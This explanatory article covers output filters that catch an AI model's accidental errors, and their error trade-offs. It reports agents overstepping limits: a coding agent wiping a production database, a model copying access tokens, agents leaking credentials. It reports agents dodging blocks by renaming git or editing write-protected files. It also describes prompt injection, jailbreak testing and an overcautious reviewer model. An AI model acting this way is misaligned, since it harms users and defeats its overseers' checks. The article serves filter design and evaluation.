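# Output filters that catch an AI model's own accidental errors

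## How does a filter against accidents differ from a filter against misuse?

An output filter checks what an AI model has written, or is about to do, before the text reaches the user or the action takes effect. Developers put these filters around chatbots, where they check text, and around agents, which are models that use software tools to do things such as run commands, edit files, send messages and issue refunds. Guardrail, safeguard and monitor are common names for much the same thing.

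A misuse filter denies harmful help to people who seek it, such as someone who wants to make a chemical weapon, and some of those people try to get round it. An accident filter catches harmful or wrong output that the user did not ask for and would not want, such as a summary that contradicts its source or a command that deletes the wrong folder. An accident normally follows a benign request, meaning one that has no harmful intent and would harm nobody if fulfilled properly. Researchers worried about accidents well before chatbots were widely used. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor system design.

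### Where a filter sits and what it consists of

A filter can screen a model's input or its output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on blocking attempts to extract dangerous information, describes an input classifier that screens the user's message and an output classifier that screens the answer while the model is still writing it. Input filters are of little use against accidents, because the request is harmless and the error arises later. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that some attacks also look harmless in the prompt and become malicious only in the action. It adds that output filters take more time and computing power, because they have to wait for the model and then process more data. With an agent, the output filter sits between the proposed action and its execution, the last point at which a deletion can be prevented.

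The simplest filter is a list of words or patterns. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, describes a system that checks the user's message for "yes", "confirm" or "proceed" before it lets an agent take a binding step. This rule is predictable and takes little compute, but it would let the agent proceed after either "yes, delete it" or "yes, I saw it, leave it alone". A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score each output, and the filter blocks any output that scores above a set threshold. Some classifiers also need very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to internal signals that the guarded model already computes as it writes.

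A second language model can also judge the output against written instructions. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which presents a defence framework for agents, compares a language-model classifier with text-similarity lookup, a hybrid of the two and a purpose-trained classifier. It chooses the language model for its balance of speed, ease of deployment and ability to handle many kinds of agent. Many systems combine several kinds of filter. In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, the probe screens all traffic, and a classifier that uses more compute examines only what the probe has flagged.

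### The basic error measures

A false positive is acceptable output that the filter blocks, and a false negative is bad output that it lets through. The invented counts below show how the usual measures follow from these two kinds of error. A model gives 1,000 answers to benign requests, and 20 of them are bad.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
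| Acceptable outputs | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base error rate is how often the model errs before any filter acts, here 2%. Recall is the share of bad outputs that the filter catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 20%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the filter blocks, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked outputs that were bad, 16 of 65, or about 25%. Precision is low because acceptable outputs far outnumber bad ones, so even a 5% false positive rate blocks more acceptable outputs than bad ones.

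Few reports on filters give all of these figures. Many give the false positive and false negative rates, but calculating precision also requires the base error rate.

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more bad output but also blocks more good output. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a study of guardrails on tool-using agents, found that the settings that caught more unauthorised actions also flagged more harmless, authorised ones.

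The table takes for granted that somebody can say which outputs were bad. That depends on what the filter is for.

### The same output with different causes

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task and that the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the hosting company's interface let a single call wipe a storage volume and its backups without confirmation.

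Nobody had asked for the deletion. If the company had been retiring the product and its administrator had told the agent to delete everything, the agent could have run exactly the same command, and it would have been right. The same command would have been misuse if a dismissed employee with a working password had given the instruction out of spite.

The same text can result from misuse or from an accident. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) discusses a request for the current, battery and wire length needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. A fireworks technician or someone building a bomb might ask for this. If a model put the same figures unasked into a school worksheet on electric circuits, that would be an accident.

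Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, turned such pairs into a test. Each of their fifty scenarios keeps an operation identical, including the amount and recipient, across four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, a refund is permitted while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager revokes it. A filter that always allows or always blocks gets exactly half of the contexts right.

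### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

The best-known sorting of AI harms by cause comes from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent, on the ground that this decides which countermeasures work:

- Misuse: the user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
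- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs without knowing that it would.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interplay of many people, organisations and systems, and no single one is at fault.

The areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues at DeepMind point out, and whether a harm counts as a mistake or as misalignment depends largely on what the system "knows". They count a system as knowing anything present in the system itself or in its training, even if it could not put it into words. Their example of a mistake is a system telling a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. An agent that deletes files because its training rewarded finishing the job no matter what harm it did might, by this definition, be misaligned. An accident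 filter therefore covers what they call mistakes and some of what they call misalignment.

Other sources name or divide the risks differently. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that announced the DeepMind paper, uses "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes". The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the policy institute IISD, has only three categories. One of them, malfunctions, covers both unreliability and loss of control over AI.

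Shah and colleagues name mistakes as a risk area but set them aside. Their paper deals only with severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work as well for AI. They add that defences needed against adversaries anyway should also be strong enough to stop mistakes, and that general work on making systems more capable already reduces mistakes, which come from a lack of ability or information. They allow two exceptions: research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone recognises the danger, and military uses, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes.

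The paper lists a few remedies for the mistakes that remain. One is a "shield", an accident filter that verifies that an action is safe before a system carries it out. The paper's example is an AI system for cooling data centres that used a shield, among other measures, to stay within safe operating limits.

This is a reasonable way to limit a paper's scope, but it leaves everyday accidents largely unaddressed. The loss of PocketOS's database disrupted many businesses for a weekend at most, which is far below the bar for severe harm. The claim about adversarial defences also holds only if the defence targets the same harm. A classifier for weapons chemistry may be extremely hard to fool and still not stop a model from deleting a database.

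### Anthropic's four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in place of a human. It gives a narrower list of four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the user's goal but pursues it by taking a step the user never authorised, such as using a password it came across or deleting something in the way. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. Someone may divert it from the user's task through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a file, web page or tool result. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

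Recent research has focused most on overeager behaviour. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish it from scheming because an overeager model is still trying to achieve what the user wants. They cite a case that OpenAI reported involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had asked only that it keep a computing job alive, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart the job. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received the same request to tidy up, and three of them destroyed an old settings file. In *SNARE* (2026), all four agents leaked production credentials when asked to move an old database to a new format. About one in five of the benign tasks in that benchmark triggered overeager behaviour, but the benchmark was designed to provoke it, so the rate in ordinary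 work could well be much lower.

An overeager step and an honest mistake can cause the same harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, distinguishes them by examining the agent's written reasoning. If the agent planned the harmful step, it misjudged what was acceptable. If it meant to do something harmless but, say, clicked the wrong button, the error was one of skill, and a more capable model may not make it.

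According to Anthropic, the difference hardly matters when the model is about to act, because "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action." Anthropic still tuned its filter for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because those were the cases it had real examples of.

### Worst case and average

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference between accident and attack with an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message, and noise on the line may garble it. She can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something has changed. This works well against noise but fails against Eve, who intercepts the message, alters it and calculates a new checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key, so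 that Eve can't produce a valid one even if she knows how the code works.

A filter that stops 99 of every 100 bad outputs lets through 1% of accidental ones, but an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. If each try is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. Real attackers should do better than this, since they learn from their failures and can reuse and share any trick that works.

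For this reason developers test misuse filters by paying people to break them. Cunningham and colleagues asked such testers, known as red-teamers, to find a jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards) that would draw out detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One version of the filter allowed only two serious attacks in 226,000 queries. That average is very low, less than one in 100,000, but one of the two attacks worked on all eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues also reported that this attack took 100 hours to find, against an average of 27 hours for comparable attacks on the previous system. The time needed to find an attack would not be a meaningful measure for an accident filter, because nobody is searching for its weak spot.

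The main measure of an accident filter is how much harm gets through in ordinary use, with an irreversible deletion weighing more than a clumsy sentence. Developers can estimate this from a fair sample of real work, and results from attacks are a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's filter missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks and warns readers not to take this for the miss rate on real traffic. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) notes that image recognition researchers have long tested a system's resistance to common kinds of corruption separately from its resistance to the worst change an adversary can devise.

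### The user's wishes

The user's wishes determine what an accident filter should allow, so the filter needs information about them. Anthropic tried a version of its coding filter that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. When the company later examined real sessions for harm, it graded each one on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Without the second grade, deleting a database at the user's request would have counted as a serious accident.

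The user of a misuse filter may want to cause harm, and what users say about their intentions is weak evidence. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the question about the pyrotechnic charge in two wordings that requested exactly the same information. The model answered the drier wording in full and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Anyone who is refused can reword the question, and a person with bad intentions has good reason to do so.

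The two filters treat explicit requests in opposite ways. A clear, specific instruction to delete a database is the best reason for an accident filter to allow the deletion, while a clear, specific demand for a nerve agent recipe strengthens the case for a misuse filter to block it. An accident filter can also ask the user to confirm, and a yes normally settles the matter, but a misuse filter gains nothing from asking a would-be poisoner to confirm.

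### One filter or two?

There is a reasonable case for judging the output alone and ignoring its cause, because intent is hard to read. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a position paper on permissions for agents, argues that a system can estimate what a user wants but can never verify it, even afterwards, because nobody can observe the user's mind. At OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues responded to the problem of rewording by training models with a reward equal to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a plainly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. On requests that could serve good or bad ends, the resulting model was safer than a matching model trained to refuse, and on openly malicious requests it was about as safe. Although this is a training method, the same reasoning applies to filters, since it matters little who asked for a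 text that is too dangerous to release.

In some cases, the argument is even stronger for agents. Anthropic describes an agent that opens a file, finds an instruction to send secret settings to an outside address, and obeys. A filter can stop this without access to the file, because sending secrets to a stranger departs from the user's request, whatever prompted it. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, likewise uses one prompt for both purposes. The prompt tells its guardrail models to block deletions that the user's instruction does not clearly confirm and plans that follow "suspicious/jailbreak-like instructions".

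A filter often needs to see more than the output, because the output alone lacks the information needed to judge it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that received only this cautious answer found no fault with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the error.

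Using a better judge did not make up for lacking the source. On one collection of texts, Kumar and colleagues found that the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, while the worst judge with it had 0.775. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, and guessing scores 0.5.

The same is true of permissions. Jing and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, which sorts text by a fixed list of unsafe content, as a control. It allowed all 80 of the permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Qwen3Guard was not built to check permissions, but the result shows that a filter for harmful content cannot also serve as a filter for unauthorised actions. Two other reviewers, which could apply a written policy to the evidence in each case, judged all 160 operations correctly. One of them did much worse on a harder set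 of access rules taken from real software, where it rejected 174 of 767 legitimate requests.

Even misuse filters have needed more context than the output alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent without the question. They replaced their separate input and output classifiers with one that evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation.

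A weaker but more plausible proposal is a single filter that receives the whole context. A capable language model can probably catch both accidents and misuse. It would still need two rules about consent, since the user's permission excuses a deletion but not a weapon. OpenAI's own policy takes the user's intent into account. Yuan and colleagues write that if a user states a clear wish to do harm, the model should decline even general information that it would otherwise give. A combined filter would also need two sets of tests, because a filter that stops attackers may still misjudge ordinary work. *Influence Is Not Authority* looked at guardrails that use signs of what influenced an agent's action to tell an attack from legitimate work. One of them, AttriGuard, blocked 113 of 240 authorised actions and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones. The difference may be due to chance, but these figures give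 no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions more often than authorised ones.

Anthropic's filter has moved towards this kind of split within one system. It lifts most of its blocks if the user has authorised the action. In August 2026 the company described "hard denies", actions the filter should never approve even at the user's request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. These protect users in case the filter has misread their consent or somebody else has forged it. They are not quite a misuse filter, because users can still run the command by hand.

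### Where the distinction blurs

Prompt injection has features of both accidents and misuse. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their operators, sorts harms by the operator's intent and so classes injection as unintentional harm, alongside plain misunderstandings. Lin and colleagues class it as a security problem, alongside hacking. Both are right, because the user is innocent but the attacker who planted the text is not. A filter against injection therefore has to judge outputs by what the user wants, as an accident filter does, and deal with attackers who adapt, as a misuse filter does. A misaligned model would pose a similar mix of problems, with the model itself as the adversary.

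An overeager agent can also behave like an opponent, even without ill will. Anthropic found that when a rule blocked its model Claude Mythos 5 from using the version-control program git, the model gave the program another name and carried on. Lim and Neo gave three models a task that required editing a write-protected file. When they added a written instruction not to bypass such protections, two of the models stopped doing so, but the third, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, sometimes still did. An accident filter's average performance, measured on agents that accept a block, may therefore overstate how well it works on agents that try to get around one.

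When a request is vague, it can be hard to tell whether an agent has made a mistake or done what the user wanted. A user at Anthropic told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's filter would block this, since the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A user who did mean the shared branches would call the block a false positive, and neither the request nor the command shows which branches the user meant. Questions can be ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic instructs its filter to treat "can we fix this?" as a question and not as an order, although many people who type it want the problem fixed.

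Experts do not always agree even when the permissions are in writing. Three security specialists labelled the 200 contexts for Jing and colleagues, using the written policy and the evidence, and were unanimous on 186. They would presumably agree less often if they had only a four-word request and no policy. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes that systems report a pass or fail on whether an action follows the rules and, separately, an explicitly uncertain score for whether it matches what the user wanted. An accident filter's error rates depend partly on that uncertain score, so two evaluators with the same log of blocked actions can calculate different false positive rates.

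## How can caught errors be weighed against false positives?

A filter's recall means little without its false positive rate, since lowering the threshold raises both. The best combination depends on how much harm missed errors and false alarms each do. Researchers have worked out much of the method on filters for harmful requests and attacks, and the same arithmetic applies to filters for accidental errors.

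### Moving the threshold

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Jev, a hosted model that answers a question with a probability. They had Jev estimate the probability that each of 970 prompts was harmful, and blocked any prompt that scored at or above a threshold before it reached a small language model. The test set's creators had labelled 720 of the prompts harmful and 250 harmless.

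| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Threshold 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |

Adding the filter at the higher threshold stops 494 harmful prompts and causes seven more refusals of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 stops only another 16 harmful prompts and causes 17 more refusals. Such diminishing returns are typical, because the clearest cases have the highest scores, and harmful and harmless prompts look more alike at lower scores.

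An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The trade-off curve depends on which bad items are in the test. Jev's average score was 0.98 on AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful requests, and 0.87 on a second set worded more like harmless questions. At a threshold of 0.50, the system answered 0.4% of the first set and 7.5% of the second. Someone who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

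*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of guardrail models, notes that many commercial services, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, return a verdict without a score. Outside testers can therefore measure only one point on each such service's curve of caught errors against false positives.

### Comparing two filters

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a tiered filter, which blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the language model answered and Jev then checked the answer. The tiered filter refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 10.8% for the simple filter at 0.50, but the system answered 5.6% of harmful ones, compared with 2.4%. Each design did better on one measure, so these figures can't show which is better overall.

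The simple and tiered filters can be compared fairly by setting both to the same false positive rate and measuring what each catches. With refusals limited to 4%, the simple filter left 4.6% of harmful prompts answered, fewer than the tiered design as first reported. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned the tiered design's thresholds as well, it left 3.9% answered. With refusals limited to 10%, the figures were 2.4% for the simple filter and 2.1% for the tiered one. Most of the apparent benefit of a second check came from a more lenient threshold.

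Filters with similar summary scores can perform very differently at the same false positive rate. The most common summary score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares its classifier with seven other models. On harmful requests, the classifier had an F1 of 88.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, had 88.5%. When each model was limited to flagging 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

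DeepSeek's normal verdicts flagged 8.6% of safe requests, so it needed a stricter threshold to meet the limit. Its scores are close to 0 or 1, so it is hard to tighten the threshold without losing many true detections. At a false positive limit of 10%, the gap in detection rates almost disappears (88.6% against 87.3%). The comparison therefore has to use the false positive rate the operator can accept, since another rate may give a different result.

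AUROC has a similar weakness because it averages over thresholds nobody would use. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection detectors on 47,611 examples. The detector Jev had an AUROC of 0.871 but caught only 12.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, had a higher AUROC, 0.897, but caught only 8.4% at that rate.

Many published comparisons don't set the filters to the same false positive rate. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, language models trained to label text safe or unsafe, on prompts, written reasoning and final answers. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 had far higher false positive rates than false negative rates, while WildGuard and LlamaGuard-4 had the reverse. *TRACE* used the guards' verdicts unadjusted, so some of this spread may reflect how strictly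 each guard's developers set it. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on final answers, with a false positive rate of 14.76% and a false negative rate of 10.60%.

### Rare errors and low precision

In that test, 83% of YuFeng-XGuard-8B's flags were correct, but 45% of the answers were unsafe. If 1% were unsafe, and the guard still missed unsafe answers and flagged safe ones at the same rates, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

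A hypothetical filter with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, applied to 100,000 requests, shows why.

| Base error rate | Errors | Errors caught | Good answers | Good answers blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 99,000 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 99,900 | 999 | 7% |

Nothing about the filter changes from row to row. As the model errs less, the filter has fewer errors to catch, while the number of good answers it blocks stays close to 1,000. In symbols, with base error rate *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

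precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins that each affect about ten records. If an alarm caught every break-in and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Cutting recall from 100% to 70% had a much smaller effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the lower false alarm rate.

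Axelsson worried about how false alarms affect the people who answer them. He had no experiments from computer security to draw on, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. An accident filter that asks users to confirm risky steps carries the same risk, since people who have seen twenty pointless warnings may approve the next step without reading the warning.

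A detector's precision depends as much on which harmless cases a tester includes as on how many. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, using a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of an agent's runs were attacks, the detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard cases. A tester who reports precision should therefore also state the assumed base rate and describe the harmless cases.

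Base rates are seldom known exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against deepfake fraud, recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where the base rate may be higher. A filter for a coding agent could check deletions and uploads but not file reads. This helps only if errors are more common or more harmful among the checked actions.

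### What each mistake costs

Low precision doesn't prove that a filter is a bad idea. A smoke alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten may still be worth having. To decide, an operator can put a cost on each kind of mistake and add up the two:

expected cost per request = *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

*H* is the harm done by an error that gets through, *C* is the harm done by blocking a good answer, and *p* is the base error rate. With a filter, the expected harm is *p* × the false negative rate × *H*, plus (1 − *p*) × the false positive rate × *C*. Without a filter, it is *p* × *H*.

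Suppose a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a needless block, so that *H* is 100 and *C* is 1. At a base error rate of 0.1%, the invented filter reduces the expected harm from 0.10 to 0.03 per request, even though only 7% of its blocks are correct. If a missed error does only ten times as much harm, the same filter raises the expected harm from 0.010 to 0.012. Whether the filter helps therefore depends on the ratio of the two harms and on how often the model errs.

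Lan and colleagues used the same ratio of 100 to 1, which they call illustrative, and tell operators to substitute their own figures. Choosing *H* is hard because it should be the average harm of the errors the filter misses, which may differ from the average harm of all errors. A filter that catches 80% of an agent's mistakes but misses the one that wipes a database does little good. An operator can handle this by splitting errors into classes, each with its own harm, recall and threshold, and adding up the losses.

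*C* varies too. A block that leads to a quick question delays the user by seconds, while one that ends a long unattended job may waste a night's work. Under the formula, the thousandth needless block is also no worse than the first, which is doubtful if people stop paying attention to warnings, as Axelsson feared.

### Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer

If a filter's score is the true probability *q* that an output is bad, the best threshold depends only on *H*, the harm of letting a bad output through, and *C*, the harm of blocking a good one. The expected harm is *q* × *H* if the filter lets the output through and (1 − *q*) × *C* if it blocks it. Blocking has the lower expected harm whenever *q* is above *C* / (*C* + *H*). With *H* at 100 and *C* at 1, that threshold is about 1%, so the filter should block even an output that is 98% likely to be fine.

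Blocking so much good output is unattractive, and it often helps to let the filter decline to decide. Chow's classic paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for such a system. The system classifies an item only if its most probable class is probable enough, and otherwise rejects it, for example by passing it to a person. No other rule gives fewer rejections for the same error rate. The cut-off depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error.

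The same reasoning gives an output filter two thresholds. Lan and colleagues assign a review a penalty of 0.5, half that of a needless block. If the reviewer is always right, the filter should let through any output with a probability of error below 0.5%, block any above 50% and send the rest for review.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, and in practice they often aren't. Lan and colleagues examined the attacks that Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, missed with a blocking threshold of 0.5. The larger version had given these texts an average probability of 1.1% of being attacks. Rescaling its scores on fresh data raised that average to 29% but left the order of the examples unchanged, so the classifier was no better at telling attacks from harmless text.

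The reviewer also makes mistakes. Lan and colleagues sent uncertain cases to GPT-5.5, with its threshold set to miss as few attacks as possible. In an earlier calibration test, GPT-5.5 had flagged 98.6% of harmless examples at that threshold. To miss only 1% of attacks in the main test, the system had to send more than 91% of all inputs for review, and it still blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones. Attacks made up 88% of that test, so the exact figures would not carry over to ordinary use, but an overcautious reviewer will produce false positives in any setting.

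### Per action, per request or per session

Published false positive rates differ in what they count. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of an agent's acceptable actions, and a long session contains 200 acceptable actions that are checked independently, the chance of at least one false positive in that session is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. A supplier could truthfully report either that the filter has a false positive rate of 0.4% or that it wrongly interrupts most long sessions.

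Real checks are rarely independent. If a filter wrongly flags a particular command, it will probably do so each time the agent uses it, so the same number of false positives will be concentrated in fewer sessions. Some users would see several and many would see none. The average would still be 0.8 per session, so detecting this requires counting the affected sessions.

Chat has the same problem on a smaller scale. Ovalle and colleagues scored each turn of a conversation separately. A filter that flags 5% of safe answers would flag at least one answer in 40% of conversations with ten safe answers, again assuming independence. The false alarm rate in Axelsson's example also depends on what is counted. A hundred false alarms a day is 1 in 10,000 log records, but 1 in 1,000 events if ten related records count as one event.

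A second confusion concerns the block rate, meaning the share of all traffic that a filter blocks. Operators can read it straight from their logs, whereas a false positive rate requires somebody to judge which blocked outputs were acceptable. The block rate mixes correct and mistaken blocks:

block rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

At a base error rate of 1%, the hypothetical filter blocks 1.79% of requests, nearly twice its false positive rate. At 0.1%, it blocks 1.08%, so the block rate approaches the false positive rate as errors become rare. A falling block rate could mean either that the model makes fewer errors or that the filter misses more of them.

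### Tricky prompts and ordinary traffic

Developers often measure false positives with prompts written to provoke them. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with 200 harmful prompts for contrast. One of the harmless prompts asks how best to choke an opponent in judo. OR-Bench also collects harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. These sets are good for finding filters that react to alarming words, but such prompts make up only a small share of what most real users ask.

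*PGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper that introduces a guard of the same name, reports tests of many guards on both sets and on two samples meant to represent ordinary use: Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows the share of user prompts that each of five guards flagged.

| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
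| WildGuard-7B | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| PGuard-ema (on Qwen3-8B) | 10.06% | 2.18% | 0.24% | 7.43% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.88% | 7.71% | 0.43% | 13.02% |
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |

The ranking of the guards changes from column to column. GradSafe does worst of the five on XSTest and best on both samples of ordinary use. YuFeng-XGuard-8B flags only 0.30% of OR-Bench prompts, which suggests that it rarely flags harmless prompts, but it flags more than 10% of WildChat. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* warns that difficult harmless cases may overstate false positives on typical traffic. The Alpaca results support this for every guard in the table, but the WildChat results often suggest the opposite.

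The block rates on WildChat may not be false positive rates, though, because real users sometimes ask for harmful things. Some of the blocks that *PGuard* counts as interceptions of benign traffic may therefore have been correct, and any block rate has the same problem. Wu and colleagues, who also used WildChat for their benchmark, kept only the prompts that the dataset's creators had labelled safe.

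For a filter that catches accidental errors, the answers matter more than the prompts, and most guards flagged fewer answers than prompts. YuFeng-XGuard-8B flagged 0.15% of Alpaca answers and 4.16% of WildChat answers. These guards screen for harmful content, so their results are weak evidence about filters for unwanted deletions or invented facts. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set thresholds using their own labelled conversations, since false positive rates in use may differ from those on a benchmark.

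### Too few errors to count

When errors are rare, a sample of real traffic may contain too few of them to measure a filter's recall precisely. At a base error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer will find about ten errors in 10,000 outputs. If the filter caught eight of them, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%. Finding a hundred errors would narrow that interval considerably, but would require reviewing about 100,000 outputs.

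Reviewing only the blocked outputs is much less work and gives a good estimate of precision. It can't give recall, because the missed errors are among the outputs the filter let through. For the invented filter at this base rate, about one in 5,000 of the outputs let through is an error. Reviewers can shorten the search by reading more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They will still miss errors that the filter scored very low unless they also read some of the very low-scoring outputs.

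Many researchers therefore test on collections with far more bad cases than real use contains, then adjust the results. An earlier version of *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* discarded attacks until those left made up 2% of the test. The current version keeps all the attacks and gives each less weight. For the detector described above, discarding attacks made the margin of uncertainty about two and a half times as wide as reweighting them did. Neither method helps if the collected attacks, or planted errors, are unlike the real ones.

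A small sample of good output can also give a misleading false-positive rate, especially when the same sample is used to choose the threshold and to evaluate it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of their prompts so that the filter would refuse at most 10% of the harmless ones, but it refused 14% of the harmless prompts in the remaining 40%. There were only about 100 of these, so the difference could be due to chance, but the true difference could also be larger. Ovalle and colleagues used larger samples, with 1,716 safe requests and 3,298 safe answers, and found that choosing the threshold on separate data changed no model's recall by more than 1.2 percentage points.

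Wrong labels add to the uncertainty. One of the two Jev researchers read the three harmless prompts that the unfiltered model had supposedly refused, and found that the scoring program had mislabelled a normal answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. Mislabelling one output in a hundred matters little if half of the outputs are bad, but if one in a thousand is bad, the mislabelled outputs could outnumber the real errors ten to one.

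### When the context changes

A threshold chosen on one kind of input may not hold on another. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested this for systems that look up documents and add them to the user's prompt. They took 6,795 harmful queries, collected answers from eight language models, and had five guards judge the same queries and answers twice, once without documents and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added.

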